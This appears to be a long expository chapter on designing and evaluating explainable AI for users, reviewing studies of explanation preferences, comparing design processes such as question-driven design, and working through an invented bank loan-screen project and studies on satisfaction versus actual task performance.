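People also tend to prefer a fair amount of information to very little. Ramon and colleagues found that people preferred explanations with six inputs to those with three in every condition except refused laptop loans, where the difference was not significant. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight experts used an AI system to mark arousals, or brief disturbances, in sleep recordings. Six wanted a medium level of detail, two wanted detailed explanations and nobody wanted brief ones. The sample is too small to establish what the profession wants, but the answers are consistent with Ramon and colleagues'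 findings.

Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, tested adding a reason to semi-factuals, which are "even if" explanations naming a change that would not alter the output. For the car loan, a semi-factual might be "Even with savings of €10,000, the recommendation would be to refuse." To find what keeps the decision the same, their method changes one input in small steps and tracks how much every input contributes to the prediction. As the changing input contributes less, another may contribute more, and the explanation cites the one whose contribution grows most: "... because he missed two payments."

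Fifteen people each read 32 loan scenarios and chose whether the version with or without a reason would be more useful feedback for the customer. They chose the one with the reason 69% of the time for accepted loans and 80% of the time for refused ones. The preference is clear, but its cause is less certain because the version with the reason was always longer, and no condition added an irrelevant reason of the same length. People may simply like a sentence that contains "because". The 480 choices are also weaker evidence than 480 independent answers would be, since they came from only 15 people and choices by the same person tend to resemble one another.

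Contrastive explanations have a more mixed record. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on the social sciences to argue that people request only contrastive explanations and that complete ones are too mentally demanding. In two studies, users' preferences depended on the outcome. Ramon and colleagues found that counterfactuals were less popular than rankings of inputs when the bank had granted the loan, but about as popular when it had refused. Maruf and colleagues found that users generally preferred explanations with a contrastive element, especially when the outcome was unexpected. In *“Good” XAI Design*, a study of everyday situations with 87 end users, comprehensibility was the most valued property and contrastivity seemed to have negative effects overall.

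Ahn and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier studies were inconsistent because they took too little account of the cognitive and contextual factors that affect how users evaluate explanations. The results on contrast are compatible if contrast helps mainly when someone is already wondering why a different outcome did not happen, as an applicant who was refused a loan is and one who got the loan probably isn't.

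A contrast can also address the wrong alternative. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) compared full explanations of a robot's actions with shorter contrastive ones. When a pancake-making robot explained why it had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, people preferred the full explanation. Winikoff suggests this was because they had never expected the robot to toss the pancake, and the contrastive explanation left out the fact that the pancake was ready to turn. Similarly, if the loan officer is wondering why the model recommends refusal when the bank approved a similar applicant last week, a comparison with an imaginary applicant will not answer her question.

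The effect of expertise is harder to establish because few of these studies showed the same explanations to both experts and laypeople. Ramon and colleagues found that people who did better on a short test of careful reasoning more strongly preferred specific inputs in loan explanations. This difference in thinking style does not show that a trained loan officer would want more detail than an applicant.

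### What doctors and teachers would do

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, asked what people would do with information, rather than how much they liked it. They interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers for an average of 72 minutes. Each doctor imagined being the attending physician in a large hospital and using an AI system that recommended drug doses for a patient whom other doctors were also treating. Each teacher imagined using a similar system to help place pupils in courses. Participants looked at a mock screen, thought aloud about how they would decide, and described what they expected the buttons to do.

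The researchers compiled a catalogue from 737 quotations, linking 12 kinds of information to 60 actions. Some of the information was about the model, such as which variables it used and how a different input would change the output. Participants also wanted much that a feature attribution does not contain, such as who had built the system, what other users had decided, how to get help and how a decision would affect patients or pupils. They most often mentioned cross-references to sources they already trusted, which a feature attribution also lacks. Doctors wanted practice guidelines and research papers, while teachers wanted state standards and averages.

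The catalogue divides people's actions into three types. Some are interactions with the AI system, such as opening a record or asking for more information. Others take place outside it, such as calling a pharmacist. The third type, which Mansi and colleagues call mental state actions, includes comparing the output with other knowledge or recognising another option. Mental state actions were the most common, with about 2,190 instances, compared with 270 outside actions and 200 interactions with the system.

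Counting thoughts is sensible, because a doctor who compares a recommended dose with a guideline has done something important even if nobody saw it. But the category is so broad that merely liking an explanation could be counted again. When asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, one doctor answered, "I would trust the application more." This answer expresses an attitude, so a team testing explanations should record it separately from a comparison with a guideline, which could change the dose.

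Asking users what they would do after reading an explanation can give a different result from asking how much they like it. Suppose the loan officer rates the written rationale highest because it is clear and reads well, but says she would then confirm the refusal. She likes the counterfactual about missed payments less, but after reading it she would call the other lender or open the applicant's correspondence, where she would find the letter.

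When users say what they would do next, their answers can also reveal a missing tool. If the officer would call the other lender but has no number for it, rewording the explanation will not help. One teacher in the interviews would have lost faith in the system if correcting an error took a semester, and one doctor expected an answer to a medical question within about 20 minutes. Designers would probably not learn either fact by asking whether an explanation was satisfying.

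Finally, a team can check later whether users act as predicted. Mansi and colleagues give the example of a system that helps welfare workers decide which reports about children to investigate. Its creators might expect a risk score to change workers' decisions, then find that workers mostly want to discuss the case with a colleague. People also may not do what they say they would. An officer with 40 files waiting, for example, may not make the call she described. The mock screens included features such as a search bar, which may have prompted some answers. With only 14 participants, the catalogue is more useful as a source of possibilities to test than as a measure of how common each need is.

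### Interviews, ratings, rankings and forced choices

Each of the usual ways of asking can miss something that another would catch:

| Way of asking | What the officer does | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario interview | Works through a file aloud and says what she would do next | Finding needs that nobody had thought of, and the reasons for them | How common a need is |
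| Rating scale | Scores an explanation, say from 1 to 5 | Finding out whether an explanation is acceptable at all | Small differences, since people use scales differently |
| Ranking | Puts several explanations in order | Comparing many versions quickly | How far apart the versions are |
| Forced choice | Picks one of two | Detecting small differences and estimating their size | That she dislikes both, or does not care |

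Whether people rate explanations or compare them side by side can change a study's conclusion. Winikoff used both methods with the same 104 people, in three scenarios with the pancake robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. About a third of the participants saw full explanations, a third saw contrastive ones and the rest saw none. Those who saw explanations rated their quality, and the ratings for the two types did not differ significantly in any scenario. Later, all participants saw both versions side by side and said which they preferred, if either. They significantly preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two.

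The side-by-side comparison was more sensitive partly because each person judged both versions, whereas the ratings compared separate groups of about 35 people. It also made the difference between the versions obvious. But an officer at work sees only one explanation at a time, so a preference that appears only in a direct comparison may matter little to her. Side-by-side comparisons are most useful for choosing between two versions that cost the same to build.

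When users rank explanations, one option can be no explanation, though designers rarely offer it. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of smart environments, presented 17 participants with a confusing situation and asked whether they wanted an explanation, with "I don't care" among the answers. All of them then ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation. A bank could also ask its officers whether they want an explanation, since many may not want one for a routine approval.

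Forced choices reveal little about people's reasons, so some researchers ask for those afterwards. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 participants picked the explanation in each pair that best helped them understand a software agent's behaviour, then said which properties, such as length or the amount of information, had guided them. They preferred ample information, and explanations of the agent's overall strategy over explanations of single actions. The researchers note that the example was simple and the best single action was obvious in most cases, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. Stated reasons are also weaker evidence than choices, because people may come up with them only when asked. Conjoint analysis avoids this problem by varying the explanations' properties and inferring people's reasons from their choices.

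### If 60 of 80 people choose the concrete version

Suppose the bank shows 80 people two explanations of the same refusal. One mentions "two missed payments in the past year" and the other "a weak payment record". Sixty people choose the concrete version and 20 choose the vague one, so the odds in favour of the concrete version are 3 to 1.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to analyse paired choices, turns these odds into a distance. It gives each explanation a strength, here a for the concrete version and b for the vague one, and assumes that people choose the concrete version with this probability:

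P = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The gap a − b is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). Here it is ln 3, or about 1.10. A gap of zero would mean an even split. With 80 independent choices, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.60, which corresponds to odds between roughly 1.8 and 5 to 1. The bank can be fairly sure that people prefer the concrete version, but much less sure how strongly they prefer it.

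The logarithm is useful with more than two versions because gaps add up. If the vague version beats a third, technical version by 2 to 1, that gap is ln 2, or about 0.69. The model then predicts a gap of 1.79 between the concrete version and the technical one, which means odds of 6 to 1. The bank can test this by asking people to choose between those two. If they split evenly, a single scale does not describe their preferences, perhaps because they judge some pairs by clarity and others by how expert the text sounds.

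The figure of 1.10 only compares the two versions with each other. People could dislike both and still produce it, so a rating or a "neither" option is worth adding. The figure also doesn't show who chose which version. Suppose 40 of the 80 people were loan officers and 40 were refused applicants, and 38 applicants but only 22 officers chose the concrete version. The odds would be 19 to 1 for applicants and about 1.2 to 1 for officers, so the combined odds of 3 to 1 wouldn't describe either group.

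In *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (2025), 14 people chose between explanations written by ChatGPT and by humans. They chose the human-written explanations 447 times and ChatGPT's 365 times, a small but statistically significant difference. But individual preferences varied widely, and all 14 participants agreed in only three cases. A bank with a similar result might do better to let officers choose the style than to impose the more popular one on all of them.

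We also cannot tell from the number whether an explanation is true, whether people understood it, or whether it would improve a decision. The concrete version in this example states that the applicant missed two payments. All 80 people could prefer it without discovering that another lender's payment system was at fault.

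## Choosing and following a design process

Users can vote between two wordings of an explanation, but the team still has to decide which explanations to build, who should try them and when they are good enough to release. Bad early decisions are hard to undo. A design process sets the order of these decisions and when the team should go back a step. Mangold and colleagues argue that the team has to define its goals for users before development begins, because evaluation comes only at the end of each design cycle.

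### A process that aims at agency

In *Fostering Human Agency*, Förster, Klier and colleagues (2020) offer a process for setting up an explanation system for a particular use, adjusting it and checking its quality. The process draws on user-centred design, social-science findings about explanations and established ways of evaluating them. It does not depend on the explanation method, the field or the group of users. Förster and colleagues evaluated it in a realistic setting.

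The process has two aims, human agency and appropriate trust. *Explainable artificial intelligence in information systems* (Brasse, Broder and colleagues, 2023), a review by some of the same researchers, explains the problem behind both: people often either follow an opaque system blindly or don't use it. An explanation that simply raised trust would help people who don't use the system but make the problem worse for those who follow it blindly. *C-XAI* (Naiseh, 2021), a doctoral thesis, similarly aims to design explanation interfaces that improve trust calibration, the match between how much people trust a system and how much trust it deserves.

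These are better aims than acceptance, but a team still has to test whether it has met them. If it adopted both and only handed out a questionnaire about trust and feeling in control, it would learn only about users' sense of agency. A bank that wants its officers to stay in control has to plan an application-grounded evaluation from the start, because it will need the officers' time and a stock of suitable files.

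### Question-driven design

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, start with the questions that users want to ask. They worked at IBM and developed the process in workshops with 11 designers, data scientists and researchers, then revised it after presenting it to ten more. It has four steps:

1. Designers ask users what they want to know about the system, why they want to know it and what a good answer would look like.
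2. Designers group the questions, choose priorities and turn users' reasons for asking into requirements.
3. Designers and engineers match each priority to explanation methods that could answer it.
4. They build a prototype, evaluate it against the requirements, preferably with users, and revise it.

The grouping relies on a bank of typical questions about AI systems from *Questioning the AI*, for which Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 design practitioners. The version used in the process has 50 questions in nine categories. A "why" question leads to methods that show the most important inputs or similar cases, and a question about how to get a different result leads to counterfactuals. Other categories cover the model's performance, its training data and the proper use of its output. Attribution methods can't answer these questions, which usually call for documentation.

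Liao and colleagues demonstrated the process on a model that predicts healthcare adverse events, such as unplanned hospital admissions. The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses for 45 to 60 minutes each. It first asked how they currently assessed patients' risks, then what they would want to know about an AI system that did so. The interviews produced 54 questions, between three and twelve from each person. All nine participants asked why a patient was at risk, and six asked how to reduce the risk. Five asked about the training data, which surprised the team because nobody had mentioned data when describing the system. The four who asked about performance wanted to know which patients the model might work worse for, and none of them wanted standard measures of accuracy.

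The team set priorities by counting questions, which is quick but can rank an important question low if few people think of it. It separately analysed people's reasons for asking, because these differed even for the same question. This analysis produced five requirements, including helping users choose the next step for a patient, letting them assess whether a particular prediction was reliable, and increasing their confidence in using the system. On its own, increasing confidence has the same weakness as raising trust.

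In the third step, the team used a feature-importance method for the "why" questions because it could reuse code from an earlier project. For reducing risk, it chose the Contrastive Explanation Method, which identifies the inputs that would alter the prediction most if they changed. The engineers doubted that general descriptions of the model's weaknesses would be reliable or useful, so the team showed the uncertainty of each prediction instead. This only partly answers the clinicians' question, because a prediction can have low uncertainty and still be wrong for a kind of patient the model has rarely seen.

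The first prototype listed the inputs, such as past emergency visits and mood disorders, that would most reduce a patient's predicted risk if they changed. After checking it against their requirements, the team saw that doctors could do little with the list. One clinician had already warned that suggestions must be feasible: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers therefore excluded inputs that nobody can change, and the team linked others to practical help, such as vaccine information and an order link for "pneumonia risk" and support programmes for "smoking".

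The links to clinical guidelines can point users to evidence about what helps patients, which no counterfactual from the model can provide.

A team can return to earlier steps when a prototype raises new questions, and early in a project it can change the model. The hospital team had already chosen a neural network for its performance, so it could use only methods that explain a finished model from outside. Some steps also take longer to redo than others. Rewording a screen may take an afternoon, but according to the guidebook of EXPLAIN, an EU-funded project for the process industries, retraining a complex model can take hours or days.

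For teams with little access to users, Liao and colleagues suggest using the question bank as a checklist, either with a few users or within the team. This is a reasonable compromise if a few users take part. Otherwise the team is guessing again, although from a better list than most developers would write on their own.

### Processes with other starting points

The main weakness of starting from questions is that people cannot ask about something they take for granted. The officer may assume that the model uses the whole file, and so never ask whether it reads letters. The participatory process of Eiband and colleagues (2018) could be better at exposing such an assumption. *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (2022) describes it as combining the perspectives of users, designers and providers and summarising them in three types of mental model. A mental model is a person's working picture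 of how something behaves. The developer knows that the loan model has no input for letters, so if the officer's picture includes them, the difference is something to explain.

Liao and colleagues note that Eiband and colleagues separate what to explain from how to explain it, and that choosing the format often takes repeated design and evaluation. This separation is useful in any process. For example, if officers ignore a sentence about missed payments, the team should find out whether the officers don't need the fact or can't find it on the screen.

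*Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) starts from an existing BMW model for "goodwill" requests, in which dealers ask the company to contribute to repairs after the warranty has run out. Staff had to assess about half of an earlier set of 688,879 requests by hand. The model recommends what percentage of the cost BMW should pay, but the company had not used it because it was opaque.

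In their six-phase process, the team identifies the groups with an interest in the system, chooses explanation methods, designs the presentation, implements it, tests it technically and evaluates it with those groups. The technical test checks whether explanations are faithful to the model and whether they are stable, so that similar cases get similar explanations. Neither check is prominent in question-driven design, and a bank should adopt both.

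To choose an explanation method, the team described several in non-technical language, with realistic examples, and asked 36 employees how well each met their needs. Sixteen were assessors who would use the system, eight were business experts who check it, and twelve were IT specialists who build or run it. The conclusion from the case as a whole was that sentences based on the most important inputs for a single request suited these groups best. Haas and colleagues suggest that text may suit people who must explain decisions to customers because they can repeat it without first translating a chart into words.

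The process covers groups inside the company thoroughly, but BMW's list of interested parties leaves out the car owner. In the general scheme, Haas and colleagues group loan applicants with loan officers as "model consumers", calling applicants passive and officers active. A bank that copied the scheme could easily survey only its officers and believe it had covered both groups.

They also prefer questionnaires with fixed scales to interviews, because interview transcripts are hard to analyse. Such questionnaires are sensible for choosing among a few known methods, but they are a poor way to discover a missing input, such as a letter, because designers can't write a question about something they don't know exists.

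MIND-X, a more recent process, builds explanations around the concepts that users already apply. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, illustrate it with a model that detects fake product reviews. Common methods explain such a model by highlighting words, but genuine and fake reviews use much the same words, so the highlights mean little to a shopper. In interviews, ten people said they looked instead for signs such as details of actual experience, a coherent story and believable emotion.

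The process begins with the trained model and the users' understanding of the task. A language model then writes an explanation that connects the two. Next, the team sets goals for the explanation, such as simplicity or persuasiveness, and another prompt adapts the wording to those goals and to the audience. Finally, people evaluate the result. When 166 online participants compared the written explanations with highlighted words, the written ones did better on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

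An explanation in the user's own terms may have little to do with how the model works. A shopper may care about a lack of personal detail, while the model's output depends on some statistical pattern in the wording. None of the six steps requires the team to check for this mismatch.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* organises the design work around three questions, with an ethical reflection at each step: who needs the explanation, what it should contain and how to present it. The reflections could prompt a team to remember the refused applicant. The process would make a good agenda for meetings, but the paper illustrates it with an imagined case rather than testing it.

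The table compares the processes that others have tried out on a real or realistic task, together with the one by Eiband and colleagues:

| Process | Starting point | Part played by users | Built-in tests | Does a step check control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Förster and colleagues | User-centred design and social-science findings | Design centres on them | Quality control using established evaluation scenarios | Agency and appropriate trust are stated aims |
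| Liao and colleagues | Users' questions | Interviews, then preferably feedback on prototypes | Comparison with users' requirements | Only if a requirement calls for it |
| Eiband and colleagues | Mental models | They take part alongside designers and providers | Repeated evaluation of the format | The aim is a transparent, comprehensible interface |
| Haas and colleagues | An existing model and its interest groups | Surveys | Faithfulness, stability and questionnaires | No; the user evaluation covers trust, satisfaction, understanding and usability |
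| Naveed and colleagues | A trained model and users' ways of judging | Interviews, then ratings | Ratings against chosen goals | No; perceived support for decisions comes closest |

The best process depends mostly on what the team can still change. If the model is fixed and several departments have to approve it, the phases used at BMW are a good guide. Mental models are a better starting point when users and developers seem to understand the system differently. For most other projects, question-driven design is the easiest to follow because it comes with interview questions, a guide to methods and workarounds for common obstacles. But a bank that uses it should add tests of faithfulness and control, because users may not ask for either.

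### The loan model as a design project

Suppose the bank follows question-driven design with both additions. It has several hundred loan officers, so it can find new ones for each test. This project is invented, including its thresholds, which another bank might reasonably set differently.

Before the first interview, the team writes down its rule for releasing the new screen, for the same reason that it decided in advance what would refute its assumptions. The rule is that officers using the new screen must overturn clearly more of the model's wrong recommendations than they do with the current one, without overturning many more of the right ones. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) also supports planning the design and the test together. Its layered guide treats the explanation as shaped by the field of use and the AI system, and the evaluation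 as shaped by all three.

| Step | Who takes part | What comes out | Stop when | Go back or give up if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect questions | 14 officers, 14 refused applicants, designers | A list of questions and the reasons for them | All 28 have answered and the last three in each group raised nothing new | New kinds of question keep appearing: interview five more people from that group |
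| 2. Set priorities | Designers, engineers, two officers | Up to five questions, each with a requirement | A test could show that each requirement has not been met | The officers say that the list misrepresents their work: return to step 1 |
| 3. Match methods | Designers, engineers, head of lending | A source for every answer | Each answer agrees with the model, or a named person will supply it | No reliable answer exists: change the model or drop the question |
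| 4. Build and revise | Five new officers in each round | A working screen | Two rounds in a row reveal no serious problem | Six rounds have not achieved this: return to step 2 |
| 5. Decide on release | 20 officers new to the project | A decision to release, revise or abandon | The result meets or misses the rule set at the start | The result misses the rule: return to the step that caused the failure |

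The number 14 comes from a simple calculation. If a share p of officers would raise a certain question, the chance that n randomly chosen officers all fail to raise it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If one officer in five would raise a question, the chance of missing it is 13% after nine interviews and about 4% after 14. If only one in ten would raise it, the chance after 14 interviews is still 23%. The additional rule about the last three interviews is a weak safeguard by itself, because an undiscovered question that one officer in five would raise has about a 50% chance of not coming up in three consecutive interviews.

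The team has already watched five officers work, and two of them brought files that contained letters. It interviews nine more. All 14 ask why the predicted risk is so high, and most ask what would bring it below 20%. Only three ask whether the model's inputs included the applicant's correspondence.

The team also considers what could go wrong if an officer decided without an answer to a question, because the correspondence would drop off the list if the team only counted questions. This moves the correspondence to the top. The requirement reads: "Before confirming a refusal, the officer finds any document that disputes an entry on which the refusal depends." A test can show that an officer has failed to do this, which would be much harder to show for a requirement like "The officer feels well informed".

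Refused applicants have different priorities. Most first want to know whether the bank had its facts right, and only then what they could change. The team therefore plans a separate letter for them, listing the entries that most affected the decision and explaining how to dispute them.

In step 3, the engineers can supply the attribution and run the model again without the missed payments, which gives the 18% figure. They check a sample of such figures against the model. The model can't process letters, so the head of lending agrees that staff will mark any correspondence that disputes an entry. One officer had also asked whether smaller repayments would really make an applicant less likely to default. Nobody can answer that from this model, so the team drops the question and adds a note to the screen that the figures describe the model's prediction, not the effect of a change in the applicant's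 life.

The first prototype has the attribution at the top and a link to the correspondence at the bottom. Four of the five officers never reach the link. The team moves the link beside the entry for missed payments and adds "Without this entry: 18%". In the next round all five officers see the link, but two take 18% to be a corrected risk and approve the loan without opening the letter. This is also a serious problem, even though the loan should be approved, because they would have approved it even if the letter had contained only an excuse. The team changes the wording to "If this entry is wrong, the predicted risk is 18%. Read the letter before deciding." It finds no serious problems in the third and fourth rounds, so it stops revising.

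For the release test, 20 officers work at their normal pace in the bank's own software, ten with the current screen and ten with the new one. Each handles 30 old files, including six with a recommendation based on an entry that the bank later corrected. The team chose files with known errors because it does not know whether most refused applicants would have repaid. It will release the new screen only if officers using it overturn at least 15 percentage points more of the wrong recommendations than officers using the current screen, and at most 5 points more of the right ones.

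Officers overturn 18 of 60 wrong recommendations (30%) with the present screen and 33 of 60 (55%) with the new one. They also overturn more of the correct recommendations with the new screen, 19 of 240 compared with 12 of 240, an increase of about three percentage points. Average satisfaction is 4.1 out of 5 in both groups, so a bank that measured only satisfaction would see no reason to prefer the new screen.

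The screen passes, but each group had only ten people, so two unusually careful officers could account for much of the difference. The bank releases the screen in a few branches and plans to repeat the count after three months. It holds back the applicants' letter and returns it to step 4, because 5 of the 14 people who read a draft thought that paying off a loan would guarantee approval.

### How projects go wrong

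The most common mistake is probably to choose the method first. One data scientist told Liao and colleagues that in explainable AI, what "everyone talks about is LIME and SHAP". The mistake shows when the project's documents name a method before any question from a user, and when interviewers ask people whether they understand a chart instead of what they want to know. Later, the team seems to have the same answer to every question. If an officer asks about the letter and the team responds with a clearer attribution, it is trying to find a use for its method.

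Sometimes a team really is constrained, as the hospital was by its existing neural network. The team can still list the questions its available methods cannot answer and give them to someone else, as the bank did with the correspondence.

Consulting users only once is not enough. A team that does this usually talks to them in the first month, then quotes them on its slides in support of screens they never saw. In the hospital case, the team did not notice that its list of inputs was useless as advice until it had a prototype to compare with the requirements.

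Returning to the same people every time causes a different problem, because they learn where everything is and become partly responsible for the design. The hospital team evaluated its prototype with the same group it had first interviewed. This was a good way to check whether the team had understood them, but a weak test of whether a newcomer could use the prototype. For this reason, the bank's release test excludes everyone who helped with the design.

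Designers may be tempted to test on colleagues, who are nearby and willing. You can tell that a team has done this from the list of participants, or from a session in which nobody asks what a term means or mentions a document that the designers don't know about. Four of the hospital team's nine participants came from the company. One of them, who had extensive experience of AI systems, asked the most questions of anyone. Her questions were valuable, but a typical nurse might not have thought to ask why the team had chosen a particular algorithm.

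At BMW, a third of the people in the first survey were IT specialists. Haas et al. were right to report each group separately, because a single average would have given considerable weight to the builders' preferences. Colleagues are also good at finding broken links and spelling mistakes before an officer spends an afternoon on the evaluation.

### How good the evidence is

None of these studies shows that a team following a design process produces better explanations than an equally capable team without one. Most processes have one worked case, carried out by their designers, who knew what each step was for and wanted it to succeed, so another team might find the same instructions harder to use.

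Liao and colleagues tried question-driven design in two projects at one company. The second, on crime analytics, had completed only the first half of the process. They left the final hospital system and the last round of user research out of the paper for confidentiality. The hospital project therefore shows that a team could follow the steps and that one review improved a screen, but not whether doctors made better decisions. Liao and colleagues also say that their process gives teams no way to judge when a design is good enough, which is why the bank had to set its own rules for when to stop.

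The BMW case involved real employees and a real business problem, and a technical evaluation confirmed that the chosen method was faithful and stable. All groups reported that the explanations increased their trust. It is hard to establish whether the model deserves that trust because, as Haas and colleagues point out, goodwill payments normally have no correct decision to compare with. For example, nobody knows how loyal a customer would have been if BMW had paid 70% of the bill instead of 40%.

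Naveed and colleagues had the largest group of participants, but their experiment compared two kinds of explanation, not two design processes. One kind used concepts from the interviews and, unlike the other, was also written in sentences. To find out whether the interviews helped, the researchers would have needed a third kind, written by the same language model without using the interviews. If people had liked those explanations just as much, the ten interviews would have been unnecessary. Naveed and colleagues do not claim that their approach is superior in general.

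More practical work is slowly starting to appear. In *A Conceptual Model for Implementing Explainable AI by Design*, which focuses particularly on finance, Van Den Berg et al. found that relatively few papers dealt with putting explainable AI into practice, although yearly publications on the subject rose from 186 in 2018 to 1,505 in 2020. *Towards human-centered development of explainable AI in a German SME* also calls such applied research sparse. It describes work in progress at a maintenance firm that wants software to assign employees to tasks, and so far reports expected benefits rather than measured ones.

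A fair comparison would give many teams the same model, time and access to users, and randomly assign each team a process. One group should get the same hours but no process, because any team may improve its work by spending more time on it. People who don't know which process a team followed would then test the explanations with new users, on cases that include wrong recommendations. They would record users' decisions and satisfaction separately.

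The difficult part is the number of teams. A thousand officers testing the work of two teams would reveal precisely which team did better, but the reason could be one talented designer. The sample size that counts is therefore the number of teams. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each process needs roughly this many:

n ≈ 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

σ is the typical spread in results between teams that follow the same process, and δ is the difference between the two processes' averages. Each process needs 16 teams if δ equals σ, and 63 if δ is half of σ.

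A company is unlikely to pay 32 product teams to design the same screen, but a university course could have nearly that many teams do it. Researchers have already run a similar experiment, randomly assigning different policy texts to the 124 students who wrote explanations for the eye-screening device. Those students would have made 31 teams of four. However, students are not experienced developers, and the organisers would still have to find nurses and patients to test the designs.

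## Testing whether a liked explanation is also understood and useful

Once officers, nurses or patients agree to try an explanation, the team usually chooses to measure their satisfaction, their understanding or how well they do the real task. In the invented example of the bank's release test, satisfaction was 4.1 out of 5 with both screens, but officers using the new one overturned far more of the wrong recommendations. Real experiments have found similar gaps between satisfaction and performance, and in some of them people preferred the explanation that helped them less.

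### What each measurement can establish

Researchers usually measure satisfaction with a questionnaire. Rong and colleagues list the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, developed by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, among the common ones. Respondents rate how much they agree that an explanation has enough detail, seems complete, is useful for their goals and helps them judge when to trust the system. Their answers show whether the explanation seems good to them but not whether it is complete, because people who have missed something generally don't know it. An officer who has never heard of the other lender's letter could sincerely give the refusal the top score for completeness.

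Understanding can be self-reported or tested. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, recommend measuring both and comparing them, since overconfident people may use a system too much and underconfident people too little. A typical self-report item is "I can predict how the model will behave". A test makes people do it, and there are three common kinds:

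- **Predicting the output.** The officer sees a new application and says what risk the model will give. A correct answer shows that she knows how the model behaves, including when it is wrong. She could correctly predict the refusal in this case and still not notice that it is a mistake.
- **Spotting errors.** She looks for recommendations that the bank should not follow. This is closer to her job, but someone who knows that there are errors to find will search harder than she would on an ordinary afternoon.
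- **Answering questions.** She says, for example, whether the risk would fall by exactly 11 points without the missed payments. Her answers can reveal a particular misunderstanding, but only one that the designers thought to ask about.

Performance on the real task is the most direct evidence of usefulness, but measuring it requires cases with known right answers, and it doesn't show why people did well or badly. If officers still confirm wrong refusals, the team can't tell from the score whether the officers misread the explanation or never looked at it. A test of understanding can help distinguish the two.

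### Preferring the explanation that helps less

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used the same material for a proxy task and a real decision in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. For each one, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. The explanation was a set of photographs of four similar plates for half the meals and a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised for the other half.

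In the proxy task, 183 people saw the correct answer and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, other participants judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them also saw the AI's recommendation and both types of explanation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
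| Real task: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the similar plates in the proxy task, but in the real task most preferred the ingredient lists, trusted them more and found them more helpful. Even so, they overruled the AI's errors more often with the similar plates. The preference in the proxy task therefore matched the explanation that worked better in the real one, but nobody could have known this from the proxy task alone, because people predicted the AI's output equally well with both explanations.

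Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the reason is mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, so they favour the one that is easier to work through. When they make their own decision, they can glance at a list of ingredients, find it impressive and accept the advice. The experiments did not test this directly. In a small follow-up, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. Thinking aloud is a standard way to test a screen, but it may hide the inattention that designers need to know about.

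The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each type of explanation. Participants without AI help got 46% of the answers right, slightly worse than chance, so most people probably knew too little about fat content to check the advice. Loan officers know more about loans than these participants knew about fat content. A bank therefore can't use the experiment to decide which type of explanation to use, but the results are a good reason not to choose based on which one most people prefer.

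### Explanations without content

An explanation can raise trust even when it contains no information. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. For a small job, 60% agreed when she gave no reason, and 94% agreed when she said she was in a rush. When she gave only the obvious reason that she had to make copies, 93% agreed.

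*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tried the same idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people chose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people received no explanations, ten received empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten received real ones, which mentioned calories and nutritional values and stated how certain the system was.

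Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. Only two of the ten people without explanations said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who had read empty explanations and all ten who had read real ones. Eight people with empty explanations felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six with real ones.

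These numbers are small. A difference of four people to none would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the empty explanations had no effect. All the participants also had a background in IT. Other experiments suggest the opposite effect. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to tell winning from losing Eurovision songs. People who got plausible explanations that did not reflect the AI's actual reasoning followed the AI less often than those who got no explanation. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made little sense to them. The results may differ because an empty sentence in an app is easier to overlook than a highlighted patch of background in a photograph, which looks like a mistake.

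Empty explanations sometimes win people over, though not reliably, so a team can't assume that its own explanation works because of its content. Eiband and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a new explanation with an empty one and with no explanation. If the new and empty explanations raise trust equally, the information in the new one probably isn't the reason.

### Feeling that one understands

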